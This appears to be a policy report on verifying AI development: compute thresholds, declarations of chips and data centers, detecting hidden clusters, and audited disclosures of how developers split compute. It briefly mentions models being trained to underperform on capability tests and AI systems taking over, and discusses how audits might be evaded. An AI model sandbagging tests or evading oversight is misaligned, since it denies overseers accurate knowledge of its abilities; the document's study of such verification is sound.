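Whether a reporting threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models it is meant to cover. A regulator that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have had to lower it to about 5 × 10^23 by now to keep covering the same capabilities, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. It would have had to raise the threshold if it wanted to cover only the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Three years of that growth would take the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^27, more than 2,000 times the lower figure.

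The EU's AI Act provides grounds for both raising and lowering the threshold over time. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises with them. But it also requires the Commission to update the threshold for algorithmic improvements, which are usually a reason to lower it. The Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" as another reason for updates, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

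Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think that 10^25 catches too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office has a limited number of people who can evaluate models, and nobody knows how many models they would face. The study's forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007. (The authors are outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted their view as its own.)

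This advice suits evaluation better than reporting. Evaluating a model takes skilled people weeks or months, while a developer that already tracks its compute can report the total in an afternoon. If one threshold triggers both, a shortage of evaluators limits what the regulator learns. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by setting the threshold for routine inspections of Schedule 2 sites at ten times the threshold for declarations. An AI regulator could similarly collect compute totals from every developer above 10^24 FLOP and evaluate only the 20 largest models, plus any others that concerned it.

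To identify the largest models, the regulator would need to know how much compute each one used. If developers declared 300 models only as "above 10^25 FLOP", the regulator could not tell which 20 were the largest. It also couldn't learn much about how quickly efficiency was improving, because that requires comparing models' compute with their performance.

### Keeping the number up to date

The simplest way to update a threshold is to set it by formula. Erben and colleagues give the example of one tenth of the largest known training run. Such a threshold keeps pace with the leading developers automatically, but it makes planning harder for everyone else and gives large developers a reason to disclose strategically.

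Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run might reward a developer for exaggerating. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A developer that falsely claimed a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempt many models from reporting, perhaps including some of its own. A verifier would have to check for overstated as well as understated declarations.

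Regular reviews are more predictable. Erben and colleagues recommend two a year in the summary of their study, though in the main text they lean toward a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously. Even six months is a long time between reviews, because the largest training runs roughly double in size over that period. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds, so that a developer doesn't find halfway through training that the rules have changed.

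Deadlines seem to help regulators too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study that found American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. They also suggest that Congress could let an agency change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards.

A threshold could instead fall automatically as methods improve. Some researchers have proposed setting it in "effective compute", for example 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Someone would then have to decide how much efficiency has improved since 2023, and the estimates in the table above differ so widely that today's equivalent could be anywhere from 5 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

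### Triggers based on capability, cost or the company

A capability trigger is closer than a compute trigger to what governments are worried about. Trump's June 2026 order uses classified cyber tests as its trigger. But a capability trigger can't give notice of a training run that hasn't started, and a developer may train a model to do badly on the test. Testers also can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, since they may have asked in the wrong way. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to test for capabilities. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch the models that people rely on most.

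Cost is easier to explain to a legislator than FLOP, but harder to define, because it's unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. A fixed dollar amount also buys more computing each year. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing gets 1.35 times cheaper each year, as Erben and colleagues assume, it would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 three years later, so the cost test would have raised the threshold over time.

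California and New York combine a compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, and a company that large can afford the paperwork. But a revenue test misses well-funded developers that sell little, so the research budget test in Anthropic's proposed framework is probably better, though regulators would need to define what counts as AI research. Neither test would work well in a treaty, since a government laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget.

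Company-based triggers also suit a declaration regime because much of what a verifier wants to know isn't about any single model. Suppose Acme spends a year using its 300,000 H100-equivalents for thousands of experiments, each well below 10^25 FLOP. A trigger based on research spending or on the number of chips would require Acme to report, while a threshold of 10^25 FLOP per model would not, however much Acme learned.

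## What must be declared about chips and data centers?

Suppose Acme accurately declares a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP but also has 60,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days, enough for another run more than twice as large as the declared one. Even perfect records of the declared run wouldn't help a verifier discover the undeclared chips, so a list of training runs is of little use unless Acme also declares its chips.

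To find missing chips, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centers. They argue that hidden data centers may be hard to find, that better training methods will let developers train a model across many separate buildings, and that so few companies make AI chips that a government can realistically monitor them. A verifier would first establish where existing chips are, through declarations and inspections, then check that none leave unnoticed.

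### The entries in a site declaration

The table shows what a full declaration of one Acme site might contain.

| Entry | What Acme would report | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Who owns the building, who owns the chips, and who runs them | Company registers, leases, chip sales |
| Location | Address and outline of every building | Satellite images, building permits |
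| Chip types and numbers | A count for each model | A count by inspectors; power and cooling |
| Serial numbers | One for each chip | Manufacturers' records |
| Network links | Speeds within the site and to other sites | Equipment on site, network contracts |
| Power capacity | Megawatts for the computers and for the whole site | Substations, generators, utility records |
| Large tenants | Every customer above a set amount of compute | The tenant's own declaration, invoices |
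| Planned expansion | Chips and megawatts due, with dates | Permits, chip orders, construction work |
| Transfers and disposals | Serial numbers, dates and recipients | The recipient's declaration, recycling records |

Some of these entries need careful definitions. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Under a different definition, Acme could list the same buildings as five small sites.

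OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, and outside investors own part of some data centers that carry an AI company's name. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. If only owners had to report, Anthropic would appear to have almost no compute. If the owner and the renter both report every large rental, a verifier can check that their figures match.

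**Power is a poor substitute for a chip count.** According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 megawatts, but 1.11 million H100-equivalents, because it uses different chips that provide about 50% more computing per megawatt.

Power and chip numbers are more useful together. A site needs roughly one megawatt for every 1,000 H100s. If Acme declared 40,000 H100s at a site with 100 megawatts of computing capacity, a verifier would want to know what the other 60 megawatts were for. Acme might be waiting for more chips to be delivered, which its expansion plans and chip orders should show.

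**Serial numbers** let a verifier check which chips are at a site as well as how many. Without them, an inspector who counted 40,000 chips at one site in March and 40,000 at another in April couldn't be sure they were different chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry. Manufacturers would register every powerful AI chip when they made it, and the registry would record its owner, location, transfers and declared purpose. Auditors would visit large sites routinely and sometimes without warning. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this would be harder than tracking satellites, since factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to carry.

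*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry with nuclear material accounting. The equivalent of the nuclear balance would be:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared at sites − chips in stock or transit − chips destroyed

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them individually, whereas they have to estimate how much plutonium is stuck in a plant's pipes. With serial numbers, the balance could in principle come to exactly zero. But an operator could falsify the disposals entry by writing off working chips as scrap, so verifiers would need some proof of destruction, at least for large batches.

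**Network links** matter because chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips serving text to customers exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could then run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

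**Expansion plans** are the entry most likely to turn out wrong without anyone lying. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of a Wisconsin data center in January 2025. Acme would have to update its plans regularly, and if it missed a date, a verifier should probably ask why rather than treat the plan as a false declaration.

### Manufacturers' and cloud providers' records

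A verifier could start checking Acme's declaration with the companies that sold it the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They think this concentration makes it feasible to track new chips today. Once every new chip is tracked, verifiers only have to search for hidden chips made before an agreement began. If production kept growing as it has, these older chips would soon provide a minority of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

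Outsiders can estimate who owns AI chips from public information, as Epoch AI has done. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other suppliers report. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among companies, then checks whether each company's share is plausible given its total capital spending.

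Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

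These figures are good enough to show who the large owners are but not to check one company's declaration. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips that Google designs itself ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap more than four times Acme's entire stock. Suppliers also record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installing the chips takes weeks or months more. A regulator should therefore ask manufacturers for their shipping records, with serial numbers, instead of inferring sales from revenue.

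Cloud providers know who rents the chips. Since November 19, 2026, a U.S. export rule has given them and their suppliers a strong reason to find out more about their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centers.

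The rule covers access through middlemen as well as direct customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers who train models for a restricted company. If a data center won't provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A foreign data center that already has its chips needs permission if it later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold.

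This comes closer to a declaration of large tenants than anything in the AI laws described earlier, but companies only have to establish facts such as whether a customer is Chinese, not how much computing each customer uses. An American developer could rent 300,000 chips without triggering the license requirement. The rule does require American companies to report monthly if they receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a license. Malaysia may go further. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

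Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the time each reply took would limit how far away the chip could be. Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is the secret digital key that identifies the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *The Closing Window* adds that owners must not be able to switch the mechanism off.

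The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking where exported chips are, which could be location signals, inspections or statements from companies. The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

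Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March calls for "periodic" audits. Owners who can predict an audit's date can move chips beforehand. The bill also covers only chips abroad, so it would not help anyone check Acme's sites in the United States.

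### Satellites, electricity and whistleblowers

Sales records show who bought chips, but not necessarily where the chips are now. To locate them, Epoch AI relies heavily on satellite images. The *Methodology* for its data center database describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI then counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can use.

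Estimating a data center's capacity from its cooling equipment can be very accurate. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI estimated from these that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. But Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the size of the building, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious external fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

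Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate that accurate would probably expose the lie if Acme declared 40,000 chips at a site that held 100,000, but probably not if it declared 80,000.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site must be to escape detection. They start from the figures mentioned earlier from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million chips would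 make a cluster about as large as Colossus 2.

Their figure for chips at known locations, 15%, is now out of date. It seems to come from the launch of Epoch AI's database in 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that the database then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By December 3, 2026, it covered 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval, 30% to 79%). Much of the compute missing from the earlier figure was therefore at sites Epoch AI had not yet studied, not at sites that were well hidden. Epoch AI still warns that the database is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

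Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. A site with 10,000 uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or supermarket's. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container and doesn't stand out when seen from the air.

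Electricity records have a similar problem. Unlike most offices and shops, AI data centers use power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency miners, smelters and paper mills. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. A 10-megawatt customer with steady demand is worth a closer look, but its electricity bill alone can't show that it has AI chips. At 100 kilowatts, the verifier would have millions of businesses to consider. The verifier also needs the power company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the company's records.

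Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about small sites, because an employee knows what the building is for. But a small site has few employees who could come forward. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A declaration regime would need similar rewards for reports of undeclared sites.

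The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is somewhat uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's real limit may be somewhat lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public knows about.

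The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say they are very uncertain about this. Their paper considers only what is technically possible, so it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

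### How small a cluster should owners have to declare?

The lapsed American rule would have required reports only on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, so someone would have to declare each cluster first. The American threshold is about 6,300 times higher, measured at 16-bit speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list several proposals with thresholds between these two.

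| Threshold | H100s | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run | Sites of at least this size | Can outsiders find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s: lapsed US rule; Aguirre's cap | 101,000 | 28 hours | At most about 200 at the end of 2025 | Usually |
| 10^19 FLOP/s: cap by Miotti and colleagues | 10,100 | 12 days | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
| 10^18 FLOP/s: Aguirre's license | 1,010 | 116 days | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much less often |
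| 10^17 FLOP/s: license by Miotti and colleagues | 101 | 3 years | 10,000 to 30,000 | Rarely |
| 16 H100s: Scher and colleagues | 16 | 20 years | Unknown, probably tens of thousands or more | Hardly ever |

(The times assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization. The limit of 200 sites comes from dividing the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by 101,000. The next three rows use estimates from 2023 that count data centers of every kind, including many without AI chips.)

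A threshold also needs a clear unit, which the lapsed rule lacked because it did not specify the number format. American export rules avoid this problem by using "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 has nearly the same TPP at 16-bit (990 × 16 = 15,840) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). A threshold of 800 million TPP would have matched the stricter, 8-bit reading of 10^20 FLOP/s and equaled about 50,500 H100s in either format.

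The website If Anyone Builds It, whose treaty draft has the same limit of 16 H100s, explains the choice. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24, the level at which the draft bans training. Very few individuals own that many chips. According to the website's notes, clusters become hard to find below 100 chips, and the limit would probably be hard to enforce. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would count as a cluster, even if no network connected them.

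A limit that low would be a heavy burden if every owner had to complete a full declaration. BIS's estimate for its lapsed rule works out to over 300 hours a year per company. At that rate, 10,000 small sites would spend more than 3 million hours a year. A university with 24 H100s could reasonably fill in a much shorter form listing its address, the chips' serial numbers and any transfers.

A low threshold for declaring clusters is reasonable if a chip registry supports it, but close to unenforceable without one, because it would cover clusters that satellites can't find. A verifier with the manufacturers' records can use them to look for undeclared chips. If a distributor sold 24 H100s to a company that has declared none, the verifier can ask where they are. This works much better for new chips than for those that have already changed hands several times.

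The threshold should also count all the chips a company controls, not just those in one cluster. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips may be able to work together on a large training run. Acme could divide its 300,000 H100-equivalents into 60 such groups, each far below 10^20 FLOP/s. If the rule required any company with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total to list all its sites, Acme would have to declare all 60 groups.

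Governments could lower the threshold in stages. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then going down to 10,000 over the next 30 days, so that intelligence agencies have time to improve their searches. But a state planning to cheat would also have more time to hide its smaller sites.

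## Should developers declare how they divide their compute?

A complete list of Acme's chips would show that it has 300,000 H100-equivalents, but not whether Acme used them last month to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. No law in force requires developers to report that split. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down, proposed that developers publish the split in "verified compute allocation disclosures". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how this would work.

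### From a job log to a published percentage

Each company would first keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. An entry would record who started the job, which type of chip ran it, and when. For research, it would also list the code and datasets used. For inference, it would list the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company has agreed not to keep the data, the transcript. Entries for customers' use would also record whether the results go into training. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry would identify the agent, so an auditor could follow a chain of experiments that no person launched directly.

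The company would then convert all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion can change the result a lot. Suppose Acme did its research on 150,000 H100s and served customers on 224,000 of Amazon's slower Trainium2 chips, with about the same total computing power. Research would account for 50% of Acme's compute in H100-equivalents, but 40% if Acme counted chip-hours. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

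Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company would also estimate its idle capacity, which covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

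Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the outside auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute for projects in this category went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

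The reports could start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move them as soon as possible into documents that carry real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves, to be sure they weren't lying.

### What the percentages would show

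Dean and Larsen give an example in which a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also breaks down a second example, in which the company has moved compute away from research. Both sets of figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real company.

| Use of compute | First example | The same share for Acme, in H100-equivalents | Second example |
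|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 192,000 | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 6,000 | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 57,000 | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 12,000 | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 12,000 | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 21,000 | 7% |

(The 1% is what remains after the other entries in the second example.)

A reader could tell from the first example that capabilities research got more than three times as much compute as customers did. A series of reports would show whether the company was keeping a promise to move compute toward safety.

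The reader could not tell from the published 64% share what the research consisted of. In two weeks, 192,000 H100-equivalents running at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a training run above California's threshold or for thousands of small experiments.

Percentages can also mislead without a total. If Acme doubled its chips and cut the share for capabilities research from 64% to 40%, it would appear to be slowing that research, but the compute for it would rise from 192,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents.

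The idle share needs checking too, because Acme's 21,000 idle H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, twice the EU's main threshold. An auditor would want evidence that they were idle, such as power readings.

### Which limits on research need this information?

The AI Futures Project wants these disclosures mainly as a first step toward capping research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the time to establish a more durable policy. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay from June 2026, also recommends a hard cap on research compute.

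Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unless governments switch off the chips, nearly every limit on AI research requires someone to measure research compute, even if the limit isn't a cap on compute. Suppose a rule requires Acme to wait some months before using a new model inside the company. The rule doesn't mention compute, but an auditor would have to tell Acme's internal jobs from customers' jobs, check that none of the internal jobs ran the model, and make sure that no customer was using the model for research that got back to Acme.

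Lifland applies the same reasoning to rules that require approval before training and to many required safeguards, which a company could turn off on unmonitored chips. In each case, the auditor has to check that the company's account of its compute is correct and leaves out no chips.

This is a strong argument for accounting for all of a company's compute, but a weaker one for classifying it in detail. To enforce a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, an auditor would have to account for every large block of chip-hours, but would not have to decide whether a small experiment was safety research or capabilities research. Lifland considers public disclosure less necessary than verification, and rates confidence in the whole argument as "medium".

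Lifland also argues that delaying training runs achieves much less if other research continues. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed. Anthropic's current delay may be a small example. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training for the company's next flagship model. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Without an allocation report, outsiders can't tell how much compute it has shifted along with them.

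### How accurate could an audit be?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies tried to evade it. They identify at least seven ways to do so, and are particularly worried that companies could have research done on computers outside the company or classify capabilities research as something else. Both can happen without anybody explicitly lying, for instance if staff gradually learn which descriptions attract the fewest questions.

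Dean and Larsen argue that companies and auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional auditing measures, even under significant pressure to cheat. They base this figure on their own reasoning about how companies might cheat and how much the extra measures would help, not on a trial in which a company tried to fool an auditor. Dean and Larsen also say they published the proposal fairly quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

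Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, Acme's figures could be off by 18,000 H100-equivalents. Under a 15% cap, Acme might be using 21% of its compute for capabilities research, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would be a serious violation, but the cap would still have kept research far below 64%. For a ban on large training runs, the same error would be far too large, because 18,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three months.

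There is some disagreement about whether anyone could do such an audit today. The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed compute allocation among the things a verifier could check already or in the near future. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy.

Whether developers should declare how they divide their compute probably depends on who is checking. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says a government may be able to enforce limits on its own companies without new technology, because it can threaten them with legal action. Rival states can't threaten each other this way, so they would need better tools or much more intrusive inspections.

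Outside evaluators have recently begun working with OpenAI on subjects other than compute. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will start with alignment and safeguards. They can see material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's team has six people for four months. Checking compute reports every two weeks would need a permanent team with access to the whole company's job logs.

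The companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Having the auditor also check how the companies allocate compute would be a natural next step, but they have not promised this.

### Work that is hard to classify

Even an auditor who could see every job would have to decide which ones count as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently. They also want a cap on capabilities research to slow AI progress even if companies reframe their work to avoid the label. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but they prefer to exempt narrow safety work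 and narrow product development, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to make AI safer. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

Suppose Acme trains a model to flag when its code might not work. This makes the model safer, because people can catch more of its mistakes, but it probably also makes the model better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count the project as capabilities research, since they include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is fairly clear, but under a cap it would make a lot of useful safety work compete with ordinary research for compute.

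An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), tried to avoid this problem. It predicted that most research would mix safety and capabilities, and argued that a regulator would struggle to separate them because companies know much more about their own work. It therefore proposed requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and nearly all of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. The drawback is that companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

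A report on customer use can become wrong after it is filed. Suppose Acme reports its customers' conversations in January as ordinary customer use, then decides in March to train a new model on the best of them. Dean and Larsen have a separate entry for customer use that feeds back into training, so Acme would have to revise its January report. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor could check such an agreement more easily, although companies would lose a valuable source of training data.

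These classification errors matter more once a cap applies, and a cap would also give the company a much stronger reason to mislabel the work. In the first example, moving half of "other research" into capabilities research would raise the capabilities total, which includes the customer use that feeds back into training, from 66% to 68%. In the second example, it would raise the total from 20% to 25.5%.

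### Should disclosure be compulsory?

IFP's August 2026 report on automated AI research asks companies to publish a similar breakdown, but with different classes: pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other training after pre-training, research that isn't training, and commercial inference. These classes depend on what a job does rather than its purpose, so an auditor would probably have fewer disputes with the company about them. But they wouldn't show how much of the research was for safety, so a regulator couldn't use them alone to enforce a cap on capabilities research.

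IFP also wants companies to report how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, how often people review the work they delegate to AI, and how far internal models outperform public ones. This would give a better idea of how automated a company's research had become, since two companies could each spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research while people plan the experiments at one and AI systems plan nearly all of them at the other.

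However, IFP advises against making companies disclose any of this by law. It recommends that Congress focus on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how developers intend their models to behave. It thinks existing bills could cover most of these areas. For example, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would then learn that a model had reached this point, but not how much of the company's compute the model was using.

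Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the downsides. They want measures that would have few downsides, or be clearly useful anyway, if automated research turned out not to be a serious risk. This presumably explains some of their caution about mandates. They seem less worried about revealing secrets, because they think that most leading American and Chinese companies already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in what individual companies are doing outweighs commercial sensitivity.

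A company could publish its compute shares without reducing its research, so the common objection that limiting American research would let China take the lead applies to caps, not declarations. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States would lose some of its lead by restricting compute, but probably not all of it.

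Larsen and Dean hope that voluntary disclosure could start a "race to the top", because competitors and the public could trust a company that said it was slowing down. But companies that are not slowing down would have little reason to join, and the falling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that many developers will not volunteer the information. A government that wants figures from every leading developer will probably have to require them, perhaps in confidential reports at first.

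## What must be declared about dangerous capabilities?

Acme's compute records could show how much computation went into a model, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network. To learn that, outsiders mostly depend on tests that the developer runs itself. Leading developers usually report the outcome as a level from their own risk framework and as test results in a system card (or model card), a document released with a new model.

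OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides a model's capability level. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies and testing by human experts. The group also considers other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so two models with the same scores could end up at different levels.

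Developers vary widely in how much they report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven of them in July 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 36 pages on tests for severe risks, OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 16, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no numbers. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests of dangerous capabilities for the models in the comparison, though they may have reported more since.

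### Why the companies' levels don't match

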